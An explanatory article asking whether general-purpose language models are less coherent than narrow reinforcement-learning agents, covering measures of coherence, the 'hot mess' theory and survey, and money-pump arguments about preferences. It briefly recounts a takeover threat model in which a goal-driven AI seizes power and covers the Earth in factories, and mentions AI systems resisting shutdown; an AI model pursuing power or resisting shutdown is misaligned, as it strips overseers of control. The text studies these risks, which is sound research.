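# Are general-purpose language models less coherent than narrow reinforcement-learning agents?

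## What coherence, generality and a narrow agent mean

In AI research, coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit together. A chess program whose every move serves the aim of winning is coherent in an everyday sense, while a shopper who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea is incoherent. Researchers care about coherence because it bears on how AI systems might fail. A powerful system that steadily pursued one mistaken goal would be dangerous in a different way from one whose mistakes served no consistent goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) likens the second kind of failure to industrial accidents.

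A narrow reinforcement-learning agent learns one task or game by trial and reward. A general-purpose language model learns from a huge body of text and then answers questions, writes code or carries out office work on request. Writers use "coherent" for at least four different properties. Whether the narrow agent is more coherent, as its single reward might suggest, depends on which property is meant.

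### How developers make the two kinds of system

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard picture of learning by reward. An agent is in some state and picks an action; the environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns each state into an action, or into a set of probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over a whole episode:

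V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here each s is a state, each a is an action, R is the reward, and E is the average over randomness in the policy and the environment. Designers often multiply a reward by a discount factor for each step before it arrives. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86.

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good example of a narrow agent. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learns a board game given only the rules. The state is the board position. A neural network takes the position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, a search plays out many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried. Reward comes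 only when the game ends: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The program plays both sides, at first at random. Training adjusts the network's estimates towards the actual results and its move probabilities towards those of the search. In chess, AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, then a world-champion program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

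Silver and colleagues used the same general learning algorithm to master chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate copy for each game. Each trained agent is narrow, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well.

Murphy notes that choosing a policy for its expected reward is an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility, which is one reason people think of reinforcement-learning agents as coherent by construction. But this is the aim of training, and the trained policy may fall short of it. In a 2023 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein doubts that training usually has a fixed target, because reinforcement learning often reuses stale data and trains several interacting networks at once, so each network's target keeps changing.

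In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in documents of every kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of training examples in the billions or trillions. This stage does not reward the model for bringing about any outcome in the world. Hägele and colleagues describe language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". Such a model continues a text according to a learned rule, but following that rule does not serve to increase any score.

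Next, in post-training, developers usually start with instruction training, in which the model imitates good answers to many sorts of request, and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a check that a computer can run, such as whether a sum is right or code works. Murphy shows that this training fits the same framework as AlphaZero. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is zero until the answer is complete.

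Until 2024 the two kinds of system were fairly distinct. Then OpenAI's o1 and, in January 2025, DeepSeek's R1-Zero brought heavy reward training into the leading language models. DeepSeek gave a pre-trained model maths and coding problems with known answers, let it write out reasoning at any length, and rewarded only the final result. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that in one full development pipeline, reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million hours of processor time, or 17% of all computing apart from the offline generation of training data.

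Language models and narrow reinforcement-learning agents now overlap, but their training still differs. AlphaZero learned its policy entirely from reward, while a language model's reward training starts from a text predictor. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the original. Murphy also reports a general consensus that reward training mostly amplifies reasoning habits the model had already learned from text.

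This matters for interpreting the evidence because "language model" covers systems with very different amounts of reward-based training. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) left reasoning models out of its systematic tests because they kept making up the environment's replies. Hägele and colleagues focused their tests on reasoning models.

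### Scale, capability and generality

Scale is the size of a model and the amount of computation used to train it. Capability is how well the system does a task. Generality is the range of tasks it can do at all. A larger AlphaZero network trained on chess would have more scale, and more capability if it won more games, but no more generality, because it would still play only chess. A small language model that writes passable letters and bad poems has little capability by current standards but far more generality than any chess program.

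Nearly all studies of coherence vary scale or capability but not generality. Hägele and colleagues compare sizes within one family of language models, Qwen3, and call size an imperfect proxy for intelligence. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compare 23 language models by scale and by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A higher MMLU score may partly reflect wider knowledge, so this comparison does not perfectly separate capability from generality. Still, even the weakest model in such a comparison is a generalist that will attempt any question.

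A test of generality would widen the range of tasks while holding size and skill roughly constant. Without such a test, a rise or fall in coherence as language models grow is weak evidence about the gap between language models and game-playing agents, because it compares large generalists with small ones.

### Four senses of coherence

*Preference coherence* comes from decision theory. A system's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A violation is a cycle, like the shopper's preferences among tea, coffee and water. When both conditions hold over a list of outcomes, a utility function can represent the preferences by giving each outcome a number, with the preferred outcome always getting the higher one. Only the order of the numbers matters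 at this point, so 3, 2, 1 work as well as 100, 7, 1.

Gambles ask for more. The expected-utility property requires the value of a gamble to equal the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their chances:

U(L) = E[ U(o) ]

where L is the gamble and o an outcome drawn from it. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and C is worth 0. An even chance of A or C is then worth 5 and should beat a certain B. A system that takes B anyway has not yet contradicted itself, since B might really be worth 6. But then a 70% chance of A, with C otherwise, is worth 7 and has to beat B. Enough gambles pin the numbers down, and if no set of numbers fits all the choices, the system lacks the property.

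Mazeika and colleagues test language models by asking which of two described states of the world they would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only permitted answers. The answers are stated preferences, which may differ from what a model does when it acts.

*Goal-directedness* is a property of a system's behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to say a system has a goal when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In their example, a mouse stands between two spots, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. For every level of success an agent could have at getting the cheese, they construct the most random behaviour that achieves that level. They then choose the one that best predicts what the mouse does and measure how much better it predicts than random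 guessing.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, which is the difference between the average log-probability of its moves under the best prediction (−0.50) and under guessing (−0.69). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Even a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its moves just as well in reverse. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each, so raw scores from a long game of Go and a two-way choice can't be compared directly.

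Everitt and colleagues use "goal-directedness" for a different quantity. They worry that a system may miss a goal through lack of skill, a problem that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also raises. So they divide the system's gain over random play by the gain it could have made by fully using its own abilities. An agent that fails to build the tallest tower because it is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1, or fully goal-directed, if it did its best. A more capable agent that does not bother to measure the blocks properly will score lower.

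*Run-to-run consistency*, the simplest of the four senses, is whether a system does the same thing when given the same task again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)² from the share of successes p, and average the results over tasks. Ten successes in ten give 1, eight give 0.36 and five give 0. Ten failures in ten also give 1, because the formula measures only whether the outcomes match. They separately score whether the system takes similar actions, in a similar order, on its way to the result. Hägele and colleagues' error-incoherence is a related measure, defined as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance between runs rather than from a steady bias.

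*Judged coherence* is how coherent people say an entity is when asked. Sohl-Dickstein had six researchers rank 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and institutions. He phrased the question in three ways at once: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour matches a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". These raters disagreed widely, while a separate group ranking the same entities by intelligence largely agreed with one another. Sohl-Dickstein suspects that the coherence raters interpreted the question in different ways. The first two phrasings are close to goal-directedness, but raters rely on impressions and may well give a lower rank to an entity whose behaviour is merely hard to follow.

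### Where the senses come apart

Take a program that answers "B" to every two-way question. Its run-to-run consistency is perfect: when B is the right answer it succeeds every time, and when A is right it fails every time. Yet it pursues nothing that the questions are about. If the better outcome sits behind each letter half the time, the program's goal-directedness towards good outcomes is zero, like that of a mouse that always turns right wherever the cheese is. (One could credit the program with a love of the letter B, since some utility function fits any behaviour.)

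Whether the program's preferences look coherent depends on how the questions are asked. When offered tea or coffee, then coffee or water, then water or tea, it picks the second option each time, so its preferences form a cycle. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues do, removes the cycle and makes the program look indifferent between all three drinks. Total indifference is formally both complete and transitive. Mazeika and colleagues partly guard against this problem by also checking how decisive a model's choices are, and the program would fail that check.

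A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move with a probability of one third leaves no pattern for an opponent to exploit. The player has one goal and no safer way to pursue it, but the moves vary from game to game. Against an opponent who plays the same way, the player wins about a third of the games, which gives an outcome consistency of 0.11. MacDermott and colleagues' measure also gives this player zero, because nobody can tell deliberate mixing from noise by looking at the moves alone.

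The measure works better when random behavior still reveals the goal. For example, a mouse might face four tunnels, two of which lead to cheese, and toss a coin to choose between those two so that a cat cannot learn its route. The mouse always gets the cheese, though its path is unpredictable, and it scores 0.69. A system can therefore look erratic from one run to the next and still pursue a single goal.

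Researchers disagree about how coherence changes as systems grow more able and more general. Sohl-Dickstein argues that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently, which would make a broad language model less coherent than a game-playing agent. Mazeika and colleagues report the opposite for preferences, finding that a single utility function fits the choices of larger language models better than those of smaller ones. Other researchers doubt that one measure can rank a Go program against a chatbot, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

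## The view that systems become less coherent as they become more capable

Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post starts from a common story about how AI could end in disaster. Developers build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans, then ones far more intelligent than any person or institution. These machines are extremely good at achieving whatever goal they have. If that goal differs even slightly from what people want, the result is catastrophic, because gaining power is a useful step towards almost any goal. In the usual example, a paperclip company asks an AI to maximise production, and the AI overthrows governments and covers the Earth in factories.

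He finds the individual ideas plausible, but he thinks the story depends on the untested assumption that a very intelligent machine will pursue one well-defined goal and nothing else. He calls such a machine "supercoherent", meaning that it behaves much more coherently than any human or human institution. His rival hypothesis, the hot mess theory of intelligence, is that "the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be." Coherence here is closest to goal-directedness, though his evidence also draws on run-to-run consistency and on people's impressions.

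When *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, several readers rejected its premise in the comments. One denied that most work on AI risk assumes machines will be less messy than humans, and expected AI systems to be about as messy as people, at least at first. Another pointed out that powerful agents harm weaker ones all the time without being more coherent. People kill amoebas with bleach, even though an amoeba's few behaviours fit together better than a human's. This is a serious objection to the conclusion that incoherent AI is less dangerous, but it leaves open whether coherence falls as intelligence rises.

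### Why intelligence might bring incoherence

Humans are seemingly the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals, change their goals and sabotage themselves. Sohl-Dickstein adds that it isn't clear whether smarter people behave more consistently than others.

He sees the same thing in language models. When they misbehave, they are almost never pursuing some other clear goal instead of following their instructions. They do something badly thought out, and what they do depends on small details of the prompt's wording, how the software samples words, and the random seed (a number that determines the software's random choices). He wrote this in 2023, before heavy reward training reached the leading language models, so the observation may fit today's systems less well. It also mainly concerns run-to-run consistency. A system that reacts to trivial changes in wording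 is probably not pursuing a fixed goal very well, but consistency and the pursuit of a fixed goal don't always go together.

His more general reason is that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Acting only in pursuit of one goal is an extremely strong constraint on behaviour, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and thus more complex. A thermostat only has to decide correctly whether to turn the heating on, but an assistant that writes code, gives medical advice and manages a budget has to make all of these serve the same end, and any two may conflict.

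The argument is more convincing about breadth than about skill. AlphaZero's network is far more complex than a beginner's chess program, but all of that complexity goes into one task, and its moves serve winning far more reliably. If the constraint gets harder to meet because a system has more kinds of things to do, then generality threatens coherence, and a narrow agent could become much more capable without becoming less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis is about intelligence and does not separate breadth from skill.

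### Optimisers among dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, gave the constraint argument a mathematical form in 2026. A dynamical system is anything whose next state follows from its present state by some rule, which may involve chance. A language model is one, because each word it produces becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose rule moves it towards lower values of a fixed quantity, called a loss. The team claims that optimisers of a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which means roughly that a system drawn at random would have zero chance of being one. As models acquire broader capabilities, their range of possible states and actions grows, and the team expects this to make it harder to constrain them to act as optimisers. In the blog version, they add that the number of constraints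 needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A small example shows what measure zero involves. Let a point move on a flat surface, with its velocity at position (x, y) given by

velocity in x = a·x + b·y

velocity in y = c·x + d·y

The point always moves straight down the slope of some fixed landscape only if b = c. If the four numbers are random, b and c will almost never match exactly. The same rule requires 45 exact matches in 10 dimensions and 499,500 in 1,000 dimensions.

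However, the result depends on a strict definition of an optimiser. If a and d are −1, b is 0.5 and c is −0.5, the point spirals towards the centre, getting closer at every moment. It makes steady progress towards a fixed goal without taking the steepest route, and it still does so after small changes to the four numbers. If such systems count as optimisers, then optimisers do not have measure zero, although they become much rarer among random rules of this kind as dimensions are added. This looser definition also seems closer to what people mean when they worry about an AI pursuing a goal, since they don't expect it to take a perfectly direct path.

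*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 forum post whose author had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 write the reply, raises a more basic objection. Systems that produce grammatical English and systems that can do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. The share of optimisers among all possible systems is little evidence of what training will produce, because developers train systems towards useful behaviour rather than drawing them at random.

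This seems right, and it leaves Hägele and colleagues with their weaker claim that AI systems will not act as optimisers without considerable effort. The critic replies that AI companies are making that effort, because they want systems that can solve very hard problems over long periods. Hägele and colleagues offered the argument as a motivating observation and did not test it as a mechanism.

### What the argument implies for narrow agents

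Sohl-Dickstein argues in a footnote that a well-defined training objective, such as a single reward, does not automatically make a model coherent, because people usually use trained models in new settings where the objective no longer applies. For language models, the pre-training objective is unlike almost everything people later use them for.

Another problem in reinforcement learning is that the targets keep moving as the networks learn from one another. Sohl-Dickstein compares this process to a non-conservative dynamical system, like the example above when b and c differ. Such a system keeps moving without descending a fixed landscape.

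The hot mess theory therefore makes no exception for narrow reinforcement-learning agents, but the two reasons given for this do not apply equally to both kinds of system. AlphaZero plays the same game in use as in training, so its objective still applies, while a language model's work is usually very different from predicting the next word of a document. This difference favours the narrow agent. The moving targets are a feature of training, and a disorderly training process can still produce a policy that wins reliably. Whether it does must be judged from the finished agent's behaviour and cannot be determined from the footnote.

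### The survey of 60 entities

Sohl-Dickstein accepted that "intelligent" and "coherent" have no agreed, measurable definitions. Since the common story of AI risk uses the same fuzzy words, he measured people's judgements of both qualities. He recruited 14 people he knew, who all had or were pursuing a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

Four of them each wrote a list: one of well-known machine learning models, one of non-human organisms, one of famous people and one of institutions such as companies and governments. Together the lists gave 60 entities. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. One of the intelligence raters had also written the list of organisms, which is why the 15 roles needed only 14 people. (Hägele and colleagues, who reuse the survey, give the number as 15.)

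The intelligence raters were told to judge capability and to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. The coherence raters saw all three versions of their question together, which asked about having a single utility function, having self-consistent goals and being a "hot mess". They were told to judge machine learning models by their behavior on downstream tasks, not during training.

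He tried to keep his own beliefs from influencing the results. The raters did not know his hypothesis, each saw the entities in a random starting order, and nobody rated both qualities. He then averaged each entity's ranks across raters.

Sohl-Dickstein plotted judged intelligence against judged coherence for living creatures (including humans), organisations and machine learning models. Within each group, the entities that one set of raters judged more intelligent tended to be those that the other set judged less coherent. At the same judged intelligence, though, machine learning models were judged far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this gap, because extra intelligence persists in a species only if individuals use it to survive and reproduce. He also warns that evolution does not optimise a fixed objective, and gives the peacock's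 tail as an example of a trait that can spread while making the species as a whole less fit.

He is cautious about comparing groups. At least one rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual human, reasoning that organisations consist of humans, and had no other idea how to compare them.

### Where the narrow agents stood

Sohl-Dickstein does not name in his text the machine learning models that his raters ranked, but readers who looked at the results mention several in the comments on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*: the language model GPT-3, the image models ResNet-18 and CLIP, a "linear CIFAR-10 classifier" (a very simple program that sorts small pictures into ten kinds) and AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. So the survey included at least one narrow agent trained partly by reinforcement learning, AlphaGo.

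The comments suggest that the raters gave AlphaGo a low coherence rating. One reader describes it as less coherent than the linear classifier, and another, on the LessWrong copy of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, objects to any notion of coherence by which an ant is more coherent than AlphaGo. If these descriptions are accurate, having a single goal was not enough for a high rating. But neither Sohl-Dickstein's text nor the comments show whether the raters judged AlphaGo more coherent than GPT-3.

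A reader who opened the underlying spreadsheet found that only two of the five intelligence raters had placed GPT-3 above an oak tree, and that AI models seemed to rank, on average, below everything else in the survey. If so, the survey included few or no living creatures at the models' level of judged intelligence, and the finding that models are less coherent than creatures "at the same intelligence" would depend on extrapolating the trend for creatures down to that level.

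### What the raters may have been judging

The six coherence raters disagreed widely, but Sohl-Dickstein notes that the trend is larger than the error bars. This is some reassurance if the raters were all making noisy estimates of the same quantity. If they understood the question differently, as he suspects, their average mixes several quantities, and we can't tell from a small error bar what that average means.

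A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the first two wordings of the question suggest an agent with a specific, easily stated goal, so a thermostat can be rated more coherent than Google. The last wording describes an agent whose parts work against each other, like a person who keeps making the same resolution and abandoning it. An agent with many complicated goals could be rated incoherent under the first two wordings and coherent under the last.

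Simple behaviour may also be mistaken for coherent behaviour. A ball rolling down a hill fits the description "minimises its potential energy", though nobody thinks it has a goal. One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* imagines an oak tree in a box with a lever that releases water. The tree will not pull the lever when it is dry, so it is not pursuing water by every available means, but a short description covers nearly everything it does. A rat's behaviour takes longer to describe and may look less coherent for that reason. Sohl-Dickstein himself raises a similar problem, that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but look less coherent because people understand fewer of their actions.

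The objection most relevant to comparing narrow and general systems is one commenter's suggestion that the raters were responding to generality. A more intelligent agent often has more goals and works in more settings, so an observer finds it harder to predict which means it will use for which end. The observer then calls it less coherent, even though it may be more goal-directed than a simpler agent. Another reader doubts that the number of settings matters, since ants live in more kinds of place than sloths do and thermostats work everywhere from deep space to the sea floor, and thinks variety of behaviour matters instead. On either account, a language model would look less coherent than a Go program because it does more kinds of thing, whatever the quality of its choices within each.

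The way people chose the entities could also have produced part of the pattern. A commenter points out that organisations become well known by being clever, well organised or both. Those that are neither tend to fail or stay obscure, so nobody lists them. Among the well-known ones, cleverness and coherence will tend to be negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated across all organisations. The commenter does not think this explains the ranking of animals and plants.

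Hägele and colleagues report the survey alongside their own experiments on language models. They reverse the survey's coherence ranks and label the result "error-incoherence", the same name they use for a quantity they measure by running a model many times on one task. The survey collected judgments of coherence, with no repeated runs or record of errors, so a low coherence rank is not evidence that an entity's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

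### Selection for competence

Even if coherence falls with intelligence across the natural world, AI developers might reverse the trend through the traits they select for. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that training AI systems to do useful work also trains them to be coherent. A system that keeps undermining its own efforts will struggle to compete with one that doesn't, both in the market and possibly in training.

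The survey could not detect this effect because the intelligence raters were told to ignore competence. A brilliant student who never finishes an essay would rank high on their scale, but developers would not keep a system that behaved this way for long. Sohl-Dickstein partly allows for this point by granting that a system might become more effective despite becoming less coherent, if its raw abilities grow fast enough.

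A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies with cases in which an agent becomes more capable and less coherent at once. This can happen because adding a skill is often easier than integrating it with the rest. A student can learn to solve the problems in a textbook without connecting the new theorems to anything else they know. Google can do far more today than when it had fewer than ten employees, but its activities probably fit together less well.

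Selection for competence pushes systems to act coherently within a task. It puts much less pressure on a system to make its coding, medical advice and poetry serve a common purpose, because customers don't pay for that. A Go program has only one task, so coherence within that task is coherence overall. A general-purpose language model could become very reliable at each of its tasks and still have no single goal that explains what it does across them.

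### Sohl-Dickstein's own caveats

He calls the survey a pilot experiment, based on the subjective judgements of a small group with similar backgrounds, and describes its results as suggestive. He also accepts that the trend might break down at some level of intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, as people perhaps do when they form organisations around a mission. He recommends watching for this, because he would take intelligence and coherence rising together as a warning that the more frightening kind of misalignment had become more likely.

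He would prefer to replace the judgements with measurements. He proposes measuring the intelligence of machine learning models by their training compute or number of parameters. One could estimate the coherence of living things and organisations from how much of a scarce resource, such as food or staff time, they use on activities that do not serve survival or the organisation's mission, though someone would have to decide whether play counts as waste.

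He proposes testing how well the performance of machine learning models holds up under small changes to the task's wording or to the random seed used in training. He limits this proposal to comparisons within a single domain. The test could compare one Go program with another, or one language model with another, but it would not by itself put a Go program and a language model on the same scale.

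## The view that capable systems become more coherent

The opposite view is that systems become more coherent as they become more capable. A system whose choices work against each other wastes money, time or whatever else it cares about, and a more capable system should waste less. According to the argument from exploitation, inconsistent preferences expose an agent to pointless losses. According to the argument from selection, training and the market favor coherent systems because they reward systems that finish long tasks.

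### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit of money for any swap to an option it prefers. It holds A and has 30 units. A trader offers it C in place of A, then B in place of C, then A in place of B, and charges one unit each time. The agent accepts every offer because it prefers each new option to the one it holds. After one round it has A again and 27 units, and after ten rounds it has A and no money.

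Philosophers call such an agent a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is small and the higher pay when the difference is large, so the preferences form a cycle. The academic bribes the dean $20 for each switch to a preferred contract, and after three switches has the original contract again and $60 less. Cycles can easily arise this way in an agent that weighs several things at once. AlphaZero avoids the problem when it ranks positions by its network's estimate of the final result, because a ranking by a single number can't contain a cycle.

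An agent with circular preferences can lose money without anyone swindling it. The page *Coherence theorems* on the reference site Arbital repeats an example from Steve Omohundro, whose writing on the basic drives of AI systems helped bring the argument into AI safety. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxi rides. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) adds that the money can stand for time that the agent could have spent on something else it wanted, and that nobody else gains this time.

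Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would have done strictly better. Avoiding it doesn't limit what the agent may want, since any of the six ways to rank three options without ties stops the losses.

He extends the reasoning from cycles to trade-offs. A hospital administrator who wants only to save lives can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves an expected 100 people. If the administrator funds the transplant but not the training, he could save more people by moving the money. He can avoid such mistakes only if his choices fit some consistent price per life, leaving aside items too large for his budget, even if he would be horrified to name that price. This example is closer to a general-purpose assistant's work than a cycle of trades, since an assistant has to divide limited time and money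 among many tasks.

Gambles work in a similar way. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Let u be the value of $1 million, v the value of $5 million, and 0 the value of nothing. The two preferences then require

u > 0.9v

0.45v > 0.5u

Doubling the second line gives 0.9v > u, which contradicts the first. Yudkowsky shows how a person with these preferences can lose money. A coin toss decides whether the person gets nothing or plays for the money, and a switch decides whether they play for the certain million or the 90% chance of five million. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the five million. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to move it back.

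Yudkowsky says that these examples are intuitive demonstrations and that the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result in statistics. He also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve in complicated problems.

### Whether foresight helps

An agent that knows which trades are coming can avoid completing the circle. It can see that if it takes B, it will then pay to get A back, leaving it with A and less money. It would rather have C, so it swaps A for C, refuses to trade C for B, and keeps C, which it prefers to A.

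Gustafsson accepts this and builds a different trap. The agent again starts with A. It can immediately pay one unit to keep A, and no more offers follow. If it refuses, the trader offers B, and if it refuses B, the trader offers C. An agent that refuses all three offers keeps A without paying.

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. At the offer before that, the real choice is therefore between B and C, and it would take B. So at the start the real choice is between B and A with one unit less, and it prefers A by enough to pay the unit. Because it looked ahead, the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson extends the sequence until the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

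The agent could still escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and keeping to that plan. But it would then have to turn down C at the last offer even though it prefers C to A. Gustafsson argues that this plan fails, assuming that only the options still ahead should guide a choice.

There is a good case that cyclic preferences are irrational, but it is about what rationality requires. People violate those requirements and still function well enough. A forecast that AI systems will become more coherent also needs the premise that capable systems will in fact avoid the losses that cyclic preferences can cause.

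### Preferences with gaps

A utility function requires preferences to be complete as well as free of cycles. An agent's preferences might be incomplete, meaning that it prefers neither of two options, even after one of them is slightly improved.

Suppose an agent is choosing between three holidays: a week in the mountains (A), the same week for £10 more (A−), and a week by the sea (B). It prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B, or between A− and B. The agent can't be indifferent in both cases, because if A and B were exactly equal in value, it would have to prefer B to A−, as it does A. No assignment of numerical values to the three options fits these preferences, so the agent has no utility function.

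Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that such gaps in preferences are very common in ordinary life and argue that decision theory should allow for them. The gaps matter here because Wald's theorem shows that avoiding dominated strategies leads to maximising expected utility only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. The dispute is therefore about whether capable systems will have complete preferences.

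Gaps in an agent's preferences look dangerous at first, because the agent can trade its way to an option it likes less than the one it started with. Suppose it has no preference between holidays A and B, and gives up A for B. It also has no preference between B and A−, a holiday it likes less than A, so it then gives up B for A−.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can prevent this loss by never settling on an option if it prefers one it turned down earlier. Having given up A for B, the agent refuses A− and keeps B. This policy doesn't make it act against any preference, since it never preferred A− to B. The policy also doesn't turn the agent into a utility maximiser. If its only options are B and A−, and A was never available, it may take either.

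This policy depends on the past, so it breaks Gustafsson's rule that only the options ahead should count. Even if that rule is a good standard of rationality, an engineer can still build a system that remembers what it turned down. Thornley's answer therefore seems to refute the claim that every agent must either maximise a utility function or be open to exploitation, though it doesn't show how an agent with cyclic preferences could avoid being exploited.

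### Whether the gaps would close

A different reply is that agents with incomplete preferences would do better by completing them. John Wentworth once argued that incomplete preferences need not leave an agent worse off, but he changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents*, a post he wrote with a co-author, explains why by treating such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade.

In its example, John and David share a pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese least. Of the other toppings, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They can therefore miss a route from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

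They can fix this with a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose that without the vetoes, the committee would on average make 10 swaps from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. David would lose too many anchovy pizzas, so they let a coin toss decide whether he has to give up his veto. On average, 10 mushroom pizzas now become anchovy and 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and 10 mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, which both of them prefer. When both vetoes are gone, the committee also has a complete ranking.

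Thornley replies in the comments that a far-sighted agent doesn't need the contract. He proposes the Caprice Rule, under which an agent never makes a sequence of trades if another available sequence would end at least as well by every member's ranking and better by at least one, and otherwise chooses arbitrarily. A committee that follows this rule and knows that pepperoni will be offered later will accept anchovy as a step towards it. A short-sighted committee would miss the pepperoni, but it wouldn't know that and so would have no reason to change.

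The most damaging reply to Thornley is that agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. When someone offers John and David anchovy in exchange for mushroom, they can't be sure of being offered pepperoni later. Thornley considers only far-sighted and short-sighted agents, which leaves out the most realistic case, an agent that plans ahead but is uncertain about future offers. A general-purpose assistant would usually face this uncertainty.

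Even so, closing a gap is not always an improvement. Thornley considers a choice between A and B where one of two things may happen next. Either taking B would have led to an offer of something better than A, or taking A would have led to an offer of something better than B. If both are equally likely and the agent takes A with probability p, the chance that it misses the better option is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

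A firm preference for A or B can't change this. But if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, always choosing B reduces the chance of a loss to 0.4. So the pressure to complete preferences depends on how unequal the probabilities of the agent's future opportunities are, and on whether the agent or its designers know this.

Another commenter suspects that the Caprice Rule would fill the gaps in an agent's preferences, because each arbitrary choice rules out some later ones. Thornley agrees that this could happen after a wide enough range of choices, though it might take a very long time or never happen. He also concedes that he has found no good reason for an agent to want to keep its gaps. This matters to him because he hopes to use incomplete preferences to build systems that don't resist being shut down.

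Incomplete preferences are a bigger issue for a general system than for a narrow one. A Go program's reward scores every finished game on one scale, so no two outcomes are left unranked. A language model may have to weigh a better poem against faster code, and it loses little by having no settled preference between them. Such a system could avoid choosing options it likes less than others it could have had, and still lack the single utility function that preference coherence requires.

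### Who would offer the trades

Few people are likely to lead a deployed chatbot through a cycle of trades. A chatbot that only answers questions owns nothing a trader could take, and it often starts a new conversation with no record of the last. Someone might trick it into stating cyclic preferences, but it would lose nothing by doing so.

Agents that spend money are more exposed to losses from inconsistent preferences. A purchasing agent with cyclic preferences among three suppliers could pay a cancellation fee every time it switched. A supplier might learn to exploit this, and small losses would add up across thousands of copies of the agent. But the owner would probably notice the bills and correct those three preferences, which could leave the agent's other preferences as inconsistent as before.

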